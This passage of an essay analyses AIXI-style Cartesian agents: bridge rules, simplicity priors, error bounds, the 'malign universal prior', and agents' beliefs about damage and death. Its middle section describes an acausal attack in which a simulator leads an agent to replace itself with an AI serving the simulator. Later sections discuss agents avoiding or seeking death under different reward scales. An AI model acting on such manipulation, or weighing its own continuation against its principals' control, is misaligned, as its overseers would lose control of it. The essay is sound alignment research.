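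Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a bridge rule that the agent holds with some probability and can revise. He doesn't see how an agent could manage without one. Its theories are about tiles or quantum fields and its data are about colours, so it needs some link between them to compare its predictions with its percepts. The programmers can't just write in the correct link, because they aren't certain how the machine's percepts arise from physics, and the hardware may change later. Humans had to discover their own link too; Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cooled the blood.

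An agent also needs a way to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. Bensinger warns that if complicated bridges are penalized too little, the agent can justify a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If they are penalized too much, it will conclude that the physical world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states. The universal prior weighs the two equally, because it counts only the total length of the program. This is enough to rule out the apricot universe. A bridge that spells out the history piece by piece grows with the history, while a program with real physics and an ordinary bridge stays the same length as long as it predicts the percepts.

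The next essay in Bensinger's series, *Bridge Collapse* (2014), describes an agent in Hutter's framework and its environment as two machines, Alice and Everett, that print bits for each other. Alice can never revise its one bridge rule, which is that a 0 on Everett's output tape is a 0 on Alice's input tape. Bensinger considers this inadequate for a machine with a body. However, a commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that AIXI would find a richer bridge without help, and this seems right about percepts. AIXI's hypothesis class already contains every computable bridge rule, so the remaining objection is to how much these rules lengthen a hypothesis.

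### Robots and clumps of dust

Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics. A Cartesian agent therefore has to add a long, arbitrary bridge rule to even the simplest physical theory. They think this fits poorly with the usual reason for a simplicity prior, which is that people expect the world to follow simple laws.

Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes roughly 268 bits, and picking out one second since the Big Bang takes another 59, so an address in space and time takes about 330 bits. The rest of the rule has to specify which part of the machine carries the signal, what order the pixels come in, and how a voltage becomes a number, which could easily take thousands of bits. Kosoy and Appel concede that even this is small compared with the number of bits needed to specify the state of the whole universe, but they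 see no special difficulty in learning the state once the agent knows the laws and the bridge.

They use a clump of dust to show how odd such a prior is. An address for some dust in outer space takes about as many bits as an address for a robot's camera, and a rule that turns the positions of the grains into pixel values need not be much longer than one that reads the camera's sensor. So before any data arrive, the agent considers it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the robot. An agent that expected to be wherever its own program was running would find the dust hypothesis implausible, because dust doesn't run the program.

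On its own, this is a mild defect. If the grains move more or less at random, the dust rule predicts each bit of a camera image no better than a coin flip would, so each bit that the robot rule predicts correctly doubles the odds against the dust rule. After 350 such bits, a tiny part of one image, the right address outweighs 2^330 wrong ones combined by about a million to one, even if each wrong address has as much prior weight as the right one. Kosoy and Appel agree that Solomonoff induction is extremely effective at eliminating junk hypotheses. They worry more about the few remaining hypotheses, which all predict fairly well, because the data that would separate them may arrive slowly.

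### A towel over the camera

One such hypothesis is a program that simulates ordinary physics but changes the fine-structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, once every pixel in the robot's camera has gone black. If someone throws a towel over the camera, a physicist would expect the room to carry on as before, but under this program electromagnetism would change strength. Until the towel lands, the program fits the agent's experience exactly as well as ordinary physics does, so only its extra length counts against it.

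The program already uses a bridge rule to calculate the pixels, so checking whether they are all zero adds only a few symbols to its length. A purely physical description would instead have to pick out one device among all the objects in the universe and specify which states of its sensor count as black. The bit counts below are made up to illustrate how large the difference could be.

| | Program with a bridge rule | Purely physical description |
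|---|---|---|
| Condition: every pixel is black | 8 bits | 1,000 bits |
| New value of the constant | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Weight relative to ordinary physics | 2^(−20), about 1 in a million | 2^(−1,012), about 1 in 10^305 |

A hypothesis that pairs this condition with one particular consequence has only about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, but the same condition could have many other consequences. There are 4,096 possible consequences of 12 bits each, so their combined weight is 2^12 × 2^(−20) = 2^(−8), or 1/256 of the weight of ordinary physics. The length of the condition therefore largely determines how likely the agent thinks it is that something strange will follow. With a condition of 3 bits, the ratio would be 1/8. Kosoy and Appel say that AIXI-like agents would have high uncertainty about what follows such events, which is true only if the condition is that short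 in the agent's programming language.

Experience removes these exceptions one condition at a time. The first blackout refutes every program that predicted an immediate visible change, but not those that predict a change only after a second blackout, a thousand dark steps in a row, or an entirely white image. An agent that sits in the dark every night will soon stop expecting anything odd from darkness, but there will always be some simple percept that it hasn't had yet. This matters most when the agent can cause or prevent the percept, since it may then go to great lengths over a consequence that physics gives no reason to expect. Christiano's Model 3 has the same fault with actions. Its 19-digit trigger takes little code to specify in a program that reads the agent's outputs, but it has no special significance in physics.

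Moving the agent's percepts out of the hypothesis doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the designers want the agent to make paperclips, and give it a theory of quantum fields together with a translation from fields to paperclips. Kosoy and Appel point out that this translation is essentially also a bridge rule. Once the program contains it, an instruction such as "if all the paperclips are red, double the fine-structure constant" again takes few bits to add. They therefore avoid such translations in their own formalism, where they estimate that an exception that applies when the agent sees black would take about as many bits as the agent's source code.

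### Theories of where the agent came from

The fact that humans exist is some evidence for a theory that explains why they do. Evolution is such a theory, and people who accept it can also use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. Kosoy and Appel object that a Cartesian agent can't use its own existence as evidence, because it takes that existence as given.

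For example, suppose a world like this one produces a machine such as the agent with probability 1/2 under one theory and 1/1,000 under another. An agent that treated its own existence as evidence would shift the odds by a factor of 500 towards the first theory. AIXI's environments don't specify the probability that an agent would exist to receive their percepts, so the agent's existence leaves AIXI's odds unchanged.

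But AIXI may get the same result from its percepts. If the bridge rule is an address, it returns camera images only if there is a camera at that address. The second theory makes this 500 times less likely than the first, so it also assigns 500 times less probability to the images the agent receives, and Bayes' rule lowers its odds relative to the first theory by the same factor. This doesn't happen if the bridge rule is a search, such as "find the first camera of this type, wherever it is, and read its sensor". In a large enough universe, the search succeeds under both theories, so the factor of 500 disappears. Whether the agent learns anything from its own origin then depends on which kind of bridge rule is shorter, which seems a poor way to judge theories about how it came to exist.

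The agent can also receive other evidence about its origin as percepts. It can learn about evolution from fossils and bacterial cultures, as it would learn any other regularity. A note in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* suggests that a human who longs to become a parent could infer from this feeling alone that their mind may have evolved. A machine whose percepts included readings of its own memory could draw similar conclusions. Cartesian agents can thus learn a good deal about the events that produced the robot, although none of their hypotheses can represent those events as having produced the agent. Kosoy's claim on AXRP that such agents are "ontologically incapable" of reasoning about what led to their existence therefore seems too strong.

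### How many errors a bridge rule can cause

Kosoy and Appel consider an objection to every argument that bridge rules are too long. A rule may take a lot of data to write down, but a universal predictor can learn it after a limited number of mistakes. In their version, Solomonoff induction matches any thousand-bit predictor after about a kilobyte of errors.

A bound of this kind is easy to derive if the percepts are single bits and a deterministic program of K bits predicts them all correctly. At each step the predictor guesses the bit that has more of the remaining weight behind it. If the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind it, and that weight is lost. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the correct program. It can halve at most K times, so

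number of errors ≤ K.

A similar bound holds when the true environment ν involves chance. The mixture ξ includes ν with weight 2^(−K(ν)), so it always gives the history at least that fraction of the probability that ν gives it. Taking logarithms,

−log₂ ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≤ −log₂ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) + K(ν).

Surprise is commonly measured in bits, as −log₂ of a probability. By this measure, AIXI's percepts surprise it over its whole life by at most K(ν) bits more than they would surprise an agent that knew the truth from the start. A 1,000-bit bridge rule raises this limit by 1,000 bits, and a camera that sends a million bits per second delivers that much data in a millisecond. The inequality holds whatever actions the agent takes, so it covers acting agents as well as passive predictors.

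### Passwords and slot machines

Kosoy and Appel reply that long descriptions are a bigger problem when the agent has to act, or when it has to use a practical algorithm. For the first case, they give the example of a game in which the agent must enter an n-digit password. It is rewarded only for the right password, and can try again after a wrong one. The password takes only about 3.3n bits to describe, but the agent has to try half of the 10^n possibilities on average. A ten-digit password takes 33 bits to describe, and finding it at one try per second could take 317 years.

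The error bound holds throughout this game. An agent that predicts "no reward" before each try is wrong only once, when it finally succeeds, so it can predict almost perfectly for centuries without earning any reward. Kosoy and Appel are therefore right that a bound on prediction errors doesn't guarantee that an agent will soon act well.

But learning a bridge rule is usually much easier than guessing a password. A wrong guess at a password rules out one candidate, whereas moving a motor and watching the result can rule out most of them. Suppose a robot has 16 commands and 16 motors, and doesn't know which command drives which motor. There are about 2 × 10^13 possible assignments, so the correct one takes 44 bits to specify, about as many as a 13-digit password. Guessing the password could take ten trillion tries, but the robot can learn the assignment in 15, because it sees which motor each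 command moves and can work out the last one by elimination. The action half of a bridge rule would resemble a password only if nothing visible happened until the agent produced an exact sequence of outputs. A physicalist agent would be no better at guessing passwords, so the game alone is no reason to prefer one.

For practical algorithms, Kosoy and Appel cite a result by Russo and Van Roy about multi-armed bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The result concerns Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, plays the machine that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the payout. Regret is the reward lost by not always playing the best machine. According to Kosoy and Appel, the time needed to guarantee a particular level of regret grows as the square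 of the entropy, roughly the number of bits the agent still has to learn. If so, a bridge rule that doubled the entropy would quadruple the time.

This is far milder than the exponential growth in the password game, and the true scaling may be milder still. In its usual form, the bound limits regret after T steps to at most √(c·H·T), where H is the entropy and c depends on how the regret from each play compares with the information it reveals. The average regret per step is then at most √(c·H/T). To keep this limit constant as H grows, T has to grow only in proportion to H, unless c grows as well. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the agent may still learn just as fast in practice even if a longer description weakens the guarantee.

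Computation is probably the more serious practical problem. If a learner tests every program up to some length, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a bridge rule of 100 bits multiplies the work by about 10^30. Practical algorithms generally avoid exhaustive search, and how much computation a bridge rule adds for them is an empirical question. Kosoy and Appel expected physicalist agents to learn faster, but they had not proved a better regret bound when they published their formalism.

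### Rare errors

The length of bridge rules is therefore weak evidence that a Cartesian agent would learn slowly, and better evidence that it would make rare but serious errors. The error bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them or how serious they are. A thousand wrong pixels in the first second do no harm, but one wrong prediction about what happens when the lens goes dark may lead to an action the agent can't undo. The towel hypotheses lead to this kind of error because they fit all the past data and fail only when the lens goes dark.

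The agent could try to protect itself by acting only when all its plausible hypotheses agree on the outcome. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* mentions a method of this sort, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner must either predict accurately or admit that it doesn't know. But suppose the true hypothesis needs a bridge rule 500 bits longer than the one in a false hypothesis, and the two are otherwise equally long and have predicted equally well. The true hypothesis then has only 2^(−500) of the false one's weight, or about 3 in 10^151. To include it, the agent would have to include every hypothesis with at least that much weight. A vast number of these would be absurd, and they would hardly ever all agree.

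The remaining question is whether any false hypothesis could match the agent's percepts that closely with a bridge rule that much shorter. A clump of dust could not, because its grains don't reproduce what the camera records. Kosoy and Appel worry most about a simulation whose operators store its output where a very short rule is enough to locate it.

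## Why the agent may conclude that it is inside a simulation

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel imagine two superintelligent agents. Kappa is a Cartesian agent that people build and run in our universe. Mu lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. It can't send anything here, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings and stores the simulated percepts at a location in its own universe that a very short bridge rule can specify.

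Kappa can't tell from its percepts whether it is in our universe or in the simulation. Because the simulation has a shorter bridge rule than our universe, Kappa becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is simulated. Mu makes the simulation differ from our universe at one well-chosen point, so that some irreversible act appears worthwhile, and the Kappa in our universe carries it out.

Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack because nothing passes between the two universes. Kappa's hypothesis class contains a program that simulates Mu's universe and outputs what Mu has stored there. That program has the same prior weight whether or not Mu's universe exists.

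The idea goes back to a 2016 blog post by Christiano, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, which dealt with systems that only make predictions. He argued that civilisations inside simple programs could gain control over predictions made with the universal prior, and therefore called the prior "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops the argument and collects objections to it. Kosoy and Appel trace the prior's weakness to bridge rules.

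### What the argument assumes

The attack on Kappa works only if four things are true:

1. A universe with a short description contains a reasoner like Mu.
2. Mu has the computing power to simulate Kappa's surroundings, and a motive for doing so.
3. The simulated percepts match the real ones until the decision that Mu wants to influence.
4. The shorter bridge rule saves more bits than the rest of the simulation hypothesis adds.

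To estimate how simple an inhabited universe could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under one fixed rule. The rule takes about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for an instruction that reads one cell at regular intervals, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He estimates that a universe with goal-directed inhabitants would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. The low end assumes, without proof, that some pattern of 64 cells grows into intelligent life. The high end, 8,000 bits, may be more than Kappa needs to describe our universe and its own camera.

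Mu's motive is harder to assess. Xu reasons that inhabitants who discover how simple their physics is will realise that they can influence other civilisations' predictions, and may use that influence to gain resources elsewhere. Wyeth was long sceptical of the whole argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He still suspects that caring so much about influencing other mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake. He adds that intelligent life would have to evolve fairly early in Mu's universe, and that our universe would have to be computable for Mu to simulate it.

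Kappa must also be able to work out what Mu wants. An ideal Kappa would run the program for Mu's universe and read the output, but a real one would have to reason about which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to value. Kosoy and Appel call this study metacosmology.

Chance events in our universe don't favor either hypothesis by much. Mu can't predict a fair coin flip in Kappa's laboratory, but it can run one simulation for each outcome. The simulation hypothesis then needs one extra bit per flip to pick out the simulation with the right outcome. The ordinary hypothesis gets the same one-bit penalty, because it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

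### Weighing the two hypotheses

Let u be the number of bits that describe the laws and starting conditions of our universe, and b the length of the bridge rule that connects Kappa to it. Let u′ and b′ be the corresponding lengths for Mu's universe. Finally, let c be the cost of everything that Mu's universe leaves open, above all Mu's choice of whom to simulate. If both hypotheses have predicted the percepts equally well, the odds in favour of the simulation are

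2^((u + b) − (u′ + b′ + c)).

The term c matters because Mu has many possible targets. If it picks one of N at random, it picks Kappa with probability 1/N, which adds log₂ N bits. Simulating all N still requires these bits, because the bridge rule must then specify which of the N outputs to read. In a passage that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggested that the large number of simulations would more than make up for the civilisations that never run any. Replying to a similar suggestion, Wyeth said that a trillion simulations of an agent don't carry a trillion times the weight of one. With more simulations, the address needed to pick out each one is longer, which cancels the effect of their number.

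The invented figures below show how the balance can tip either way.

| Bits | Ordinary hypothesis | Simulation, few targets | Simulation, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bridge rule | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mu's choice of universe | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Mu's choice of agent and camera | 0 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Odds on the simulation | | 2^500 to 1 in favour | 2^500 to 1 against |

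The bridge rule is 1,900 bits shorter in both simulations. Specifying Mu's choices takes only 1,400 bits when there are few targets, so Kappa becomes certain that it is simulated. With many targets, the choices take 2,400 bits, which is more than the shorter bridge rule saves, and Kappa becomes equally certain that it isn't simulated.

Both hypotheses have to single out Kappa's camera, but Mu could do this with less code. An ordinary bridge rule has to specify the camera in code, and a clump of dust is as good a candidate for the rule as a robot. Mu can use reasoning to ignore dust, look for powerful learners, and examine their hardware to find out how their cameras encode an image. This reasoning doesn't add to the length of the program, because it happens inside the simulated universe.

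Xu illustrates the principle with an invented language, python^10, in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to pass the program, in quotation marks, to the command that runs ordinary Python. Going through a second language saves space, but the program loses any safety properties of the first. In Kappa's case, Mu's universe is the second language.

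The ordinary hypothesis could use a similar shortcut, a bridge rule such as "find a powerful learner that is about to make an important decision, and read its input". Suppose the code that defines such a learner takes d bits, and picking Kappa from the candidates takes 500 bits, as it does for Mu. The total is then 1,500 + d, which is less than 2,500 whenever d is below 1,000. Wyeth points out that if a short program could define intelligence, it would be simpler to point at the agent in our universe than to go through Mu's. The argument therefore works only if intelligence is easier to evolve than to define.

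Based on Xu's figures, Mu seems to gain little by narrowing its targets further. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours Mu, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes saves 20 to 30 bits, and ignoring the other decisions saves another 10. A saving of 40 bits would decide a close contest, but it is a small part of a 2,000-bit bridge rule.

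The time at which the rule starts reading can also add to b′. Intelligent life appears late in a universe's history, and an arbitrary step number around 10^60 takes about 200 bits to write down. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so Mu could wait for one of those. But Mu's civilisation would have to last that long. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing the problem and thinks that simple solutions run into other obstacles.

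Finally, a Kappa that acts needs a hypothesis under which its actions matter. A program that never reads the input tape can't affect Kappa's choices, as with Christiano's Model 2. To influence those choices, the program must also deliver Kappa's actions to somewhere in Mu's universe where Mu can respond to them. The 100 bits in the table have to cover this too.

### The decision that can't be undone

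Kappa's belief that it is in a simulation is dangerous only if the simulation stops matching reality, which could happen after years of agreement. Kosoy gave Filan an example of how this could work. In the simulation, something wonderful happens if Kappa replaces itself with an AI that has different source code, and something horrible happens if it refuses, so Kappa makes the replacement. The wonderful thing doesn't happen in our universe, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new AI is in charge and works for Mu.

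Suppose that under the ordinary hypothesis, refusing is worth 0.9 to Kappa and replacing itself is worth 0, while under the simulation hypothesis they are worth 0.1 and 1. The two actions differ by 0.9 in value under either hypothesis, so Kappa replaces itself as soon as it considers the simulation more likely than not, and a lead of one bit is enough for that. Kappa has made only one prediction error, so the bound on such errors still holds.

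Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns on the agent need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. Echo-then-stop was longer than Echo because it needed an extra instruction to change its behaviour, but on Xu's account Mu needs none. Mu predicts accurately because it wants influence, and stops predicting accurately when it can use that influence. Both behaviours follow from goals it already has.

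Mu can also rely on the threat alone. If Kappa obeys, it never finds out what would have happened had it refused. As Kosoy agreed in the interview, such counterfactual predictions can never be falsified. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works through the same kind of threat, but there the threat comes from the reference machine.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to counter priors of this kind. But if the simulation hypothesis leads by 500 bits, Thompson sampling will almost never pick any other hypothesis. Kappa would find out sooner that the threat is false if it explored without regard to its probabilities, but a random action may be just as dangerous when the decision is irreversible.

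A system that only makes forecasts is also vulnerable, because people may act on a false forecast before they can check it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who want to know now what a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought, so they ask a predictor. They can't check its forecast for a year, and in that time they may act on an answer that Mu has shaped.

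Wyeth argues that an agent should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation that someone interferes with. Suppose that, under the simulation hypothesis, Mu has a probability p of interfering visibly at each important decision. Each time nothing happens, the hypothesis's weight relative to ordinary physics is multiplied by 1 − p. If p is 1/2, a 500-bit lead lasts for 500 uneventful decisions. If p is 1/1,000, it lasts for nearly 350,000. Wyeth concedes that fear of interference could affect an agent for many years, particularly around important moments.

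### Computing costs and rival simulators

The universal prior does not penalise hypotheses for running time, but Mu has only finite computing power for its simulations. A simulation must be detailed enough to reproduce what Kappa sees, and Mu could use the same resources for things it values at home. Xu replies that some universes may have far more computing power than others, and that a civilisation could share the work of studying other universes across many targets. He accepts that a very accurate simulation might require too many resources if a decision depended on precise historical detail.

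A prior could also penalize running time directly. The speed prior, as Xu describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which is a mild penalty. If Mu's universe takes 10^18 times as many steps to run as ours, the simulation hypothesis loses about 60 more bits than the ordinary one, so a 500-bit lead shrinks to 440. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs might be malign too.

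Many simulators with different goals might push Kappa in different directions and cancel each other out. This is more plausible than the cancellation of Christiano's arbitrary rewards, because Mu and its rivals could anticipate it and decide not to try to influence Kappa. But a single simple universe may outweigh all the others combined. The simulators could also divide up the opportunities to influence Kappa. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential universes could each act with a probability of 1 in 100, leaving the others free to act the rest of the time.

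A commenter on Wyeth's essay objected that simulation hypotheses are compatible with every possible outcome, so Kappa can learn nothing about its simulators' values from being simulated. This would be right if every goal were equally common. Wyeth answered that one universe might dominate, or that many simulators' values might share some tendency. Kappa doesn't need to know those values precisely, but if it can't predict them at all, Mu gains nothing by simulating it.

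### The choice of reference machine

The bit counts in the table could be very different on another reference machine. If a machine had a built-in 10-bit instruction for reading Kappa's camera, the ordinary hypothesis would shrink from 3,000 bits to 1,010, and even the shorter simulation hypothesis would be 1,490 bits longer than that. But Kappa's designers would have to write the correct bridge rule into the machine, and they may not know that rule. Other machines would have short instructions for universes like Mu's.

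Changing the machine changes the bound on a pure predictor's total errors by a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calculates that ordinary programs need about −log₂ ε extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, where ε is the expected reward below which the agent stops following the imposed policy. For ε = 1/1,000, a difference of only about 10 bits is enough to impose any computable policy on AIXI.

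Requiring a good machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine still leaves somebody to choose the standard, as the thesis points out. AIXI's optimality doesn't settle that choice either. Leike and Hutter show that if one machine defines the prior and another the score, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI's general optimality therefore doesn't rule out that an ordinary machine would favour Mu, though these results don't show that one would.

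Xu considers a defence that uses this dependence, in which people use very precise historical data to choose the machine at random. Mu would then need more resources, because it would have to simulate our history in great detail to find out which machine Kappa uses. The defence relies on the assumptions that such a detailed simulation takes a lot of resources in every universe and that different simulators can't coordinate.

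### Learners with limited computing power

A practical learner can't run a program that simulates an entire universe. In the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the argument needs a gap between the computing power required to use a prior and the computing power required to understand it well enough to control it. If Kappa limits how many steps each program can run, any civilisation inside a program must do all its thinking, including its thinking about Kappa, within that limit.

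A reply in the same discussion was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same task differ enormously in efficiency. A learner that tests 2^100 programs for 2^50 steps each uses 2^150 steps, most of them on useless programs. A reasoner inside one program has only 2^50 steps, but it can use them all on sensible methods. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the attack, but the attack requires Mu to predict the percepts far more efficiently than Kappa's search does.

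A limit on running time also changes the ordinary hypothesis. A commenter on Wyeth's essay noted that such limits will usually exclude a full simulation of our universe. Kappa's best ordinary model would then be a local one, perhaps of its laboratory. Such a model needs a longer description of its starting conditions, but it needs no address in the universe. Xu similarly observes that, when predicting what a person types, a simulation built around that person makes the person easy to pick out. Mu's main advantage was a shorter address, so it may have little advantage over a local model.

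Kosoy thinks the attack would survive these changes. In a review published with Xu's essay, she argues that the attack needs a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations, and enough reasoning power for metacosmology. She expects it to threaten any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI, including one built from neural networks. Such an AI could reason about simulators in the abstract, as people do, without running their universe. This counters the claim that bounded learners are immune, but doesn't establish whether the simulation would still have the shorter description in the terms a bounded learner uses. Kosoy describes her case as informal and leaves formal analysis for later. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

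### What the Cartesian boundary contributes

Wyeth changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assign a high prior probability to running on a computer. It therefore looks like a remarkable coincidence that its percepts come from a robot rather than a clump of dust, and Mu would explain that coincidence. Wyeth compares this to a dualist who is surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock and infers that a thinking creator must have wanted company.

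An engineer standing beside Kappa sees the same laboratory but has no such reason to believe in Mu, because Mu has made Kappa's percepts easier to find but not the engineer's. Kosoy described the attack to Filan as a failure of agreement, in which the AI and its user reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they see it from different places.

Mu would lose its largest advantage if the learner expected to be wherever its own program runs, because the learner wouldn't need 2,000 bits for the ordinary bridge rule. In the table, the ordinary hypothesis would then need 1,000 bits. The simulation would also need at least 1,000 bits, plus the bits needed to make Mu run Kappa's program and not some other.

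Some risk would remain for any learner that favours simple hypotheses. If Mu's universe took only 700 bits to describe, and its inhabitants were certain to simulate Kappa, the simulation hypothesis would still have a 300-bit advantage. Kosoy and Appel accept that acausal attacks on physicalist agents are possible, but they don't expect the malign hypotheses to be overwhelmingly likely. That expectation depends on there being no motivated simulator in a universe much simpler than ours.

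## What the agent believes about damage to its own hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that AIXI and its computable approximation would one day drop anvils on their own heads out of curiosity. Fox quotes his reasoning in *Anvil Problem*: neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. An agent could make this mistake without a strange prior or a simulator in another universe, even if it had the right laws of physics and knew exactly what an anvil does to a circuit board.

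### What AIXI assumes about its later choices

Written as a formula, and without the discount on later rewards, AIXI's planning gives each history h the value

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h, a, e)], summed over the possible percepts e,

where r is the reward in e. The formula averages over percepts but takes only the maximum over actions. As Fox points out, the definition assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action even if something is about to destroy or change the machine that runs it.

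AIXI can still represent many kinds of damage, such as the loss of an arm. A commenter on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* described programs that go further by transferring control of the body to a simulated agent at some point. Under such a program, later rewards fall if AIXI's last effective action damages the simulated agent, so AIXI has a reason to protect it. The formalism allows such programs, although the simulated agent can only approximate AIXI, and AIXI would have to give the program significant weight before the accident.

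AIXI has trouble learning about faults in how it chooses actions. Suppose a stray particle flips a bit while the machine is comparing two actions, and it outputs the worse one. The history now contains that action and its consequences. Every environment program takes the action as given, so the flip is not evidence for or against any of them. The next time AIXI plans, it again assumes that it will choose the better action.

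### When the percepts stop

AIXI can represent the end of its own experience. Some programs in its hypothesis class eventually run forever without producing another percept. No general procedure can exclude them all, because that would require solving the halting problem. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, which makes them a semimeasure instead of an ordinary probability distribution.

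Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. For an environment ν, it is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over the possible percepts e.

If the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step. If it dies, it receives no new percept and has no new history to act on, so the exchange of actions and percepts stops.

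"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" models death as the end of an agent's percepts. It proves that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program the 0, because the missing percepts add nothing to the sum of rewards. The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on whether the rewards it expects from living are positive or negative. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 per step for ten more steps. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so it seeks death. For an agent whose percepts never stop, the same subtraction would not change its choices.

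Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An AI that became capable enough to destroy itself would then do so before it became more dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. If the agent assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, and rewards can't be negative, the missing probability contributes 0 to the agent's value, as death would. They recover the standard value function as a special case, so this reinterpretation need not change how ordinary AIXI behaves.

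Bensinger argues that AIXI wouldn't expect an anvil to end its percepts, because the shortest program that reproduces its past experience doesn't need a special rule for stopping. Wyeth replied in a comment on Bensinger's essay that ordinary AIXI already considers histories that end, and that an ending could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

What AIXI expects after an anvil lands on its hardware seems to depend on the bridge rule. A rule that reads the charge on each pixel of a camera might then return zeros, so AIXI would expect darkness. A rule that searches the simulated world for the next image the camera sends will search forever, so AIXI would expect its percepts to end. Neither rule needs an extra instruction about death to produce these expectations.

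### Survival as evidence of safety

Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 at every step, whatever it does. AIXI's hypothesis class also contains a safe twin of this environment, which scales up the percept probabilities to add up to 1. The twin makes every percept 10/9 times as likely, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the twin against the true environment by 10/9. If the two start with equal weight, AIXI considers the twin about 100 times as likely as the true environment after 44 steps.

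Only the agent's death could shift these odds towards the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds never move in that direction, and that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. They call this an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only histories in which it is still alive.

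The theorem is a weaker criticism of the agent than it sounds. An agent in the risky environment survives 44 steps with probability 0.9^44, or about 1 in 100. In this example, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of N only if an agent in the risky environment had a 1-in-N chance of surviving that long. If both environments were equally common, most agents that survived 44 steps would be in the safe one, and they would be right to think so. The few survivors in the risky environment would be wrong, but nothing in their percepts could have corrected them.

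AIXI can also believe that some things could kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other equivalent to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the true environment and its safe twin predict the same percepts, so their relative odds don't change. AIXI can therefore be certain that it will survive on its present path and still believe that the cliff is deadly. Likewise, before AIXI first experiments with an anvil, its beliefs about anvils depend on its prior and on what it has learned about similar events. Surviving many smaller risks would make it more willing to take larger ones.

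### Heat from the processor

A fault in the process that chooses the agent's actions doesn't necessarily stop its percepts, and the machine may cause such a fault just by running. Soares used the Heating Up game, in which a box destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, to argue that AIXI doesn't understand that hardware computes it.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect its surroundings, as it does with its other actions. If it doesn't control them, the test is unfair, although with experience it could still predict that its hardware will heat up.

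But an accurate prediction may not help the agent win. In a two-player version that Soares also describes, the agent and its opponent earn 2 points each if they both cooperate. The agent can earn 3 by exploiting the opponent, but working out how takes a lot of computation. A cautious opponent defects whenever it detects heat from the agent's computation, and then each player gets 1. An approximation of AIXI that tests a vast number of programs at every step always produces this heat. It can learn to expect 1 point per round, but it has no action that reduces its computation. Wyeth's point is fair if the designers give it such an action, because an environment program can then relate the choice to the heat. Without one, the agent earns one point less per round than it could if it controlled its own computation.

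Wyeth suggests a version in which the heat damages the agent's processor and makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. AIXI wouldn't learn from experience to expect these actions, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them.

### The radiation room

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation can flip bits in the robot's processor and make it misbehave. Wyeth calls this kind of interference action corruption.
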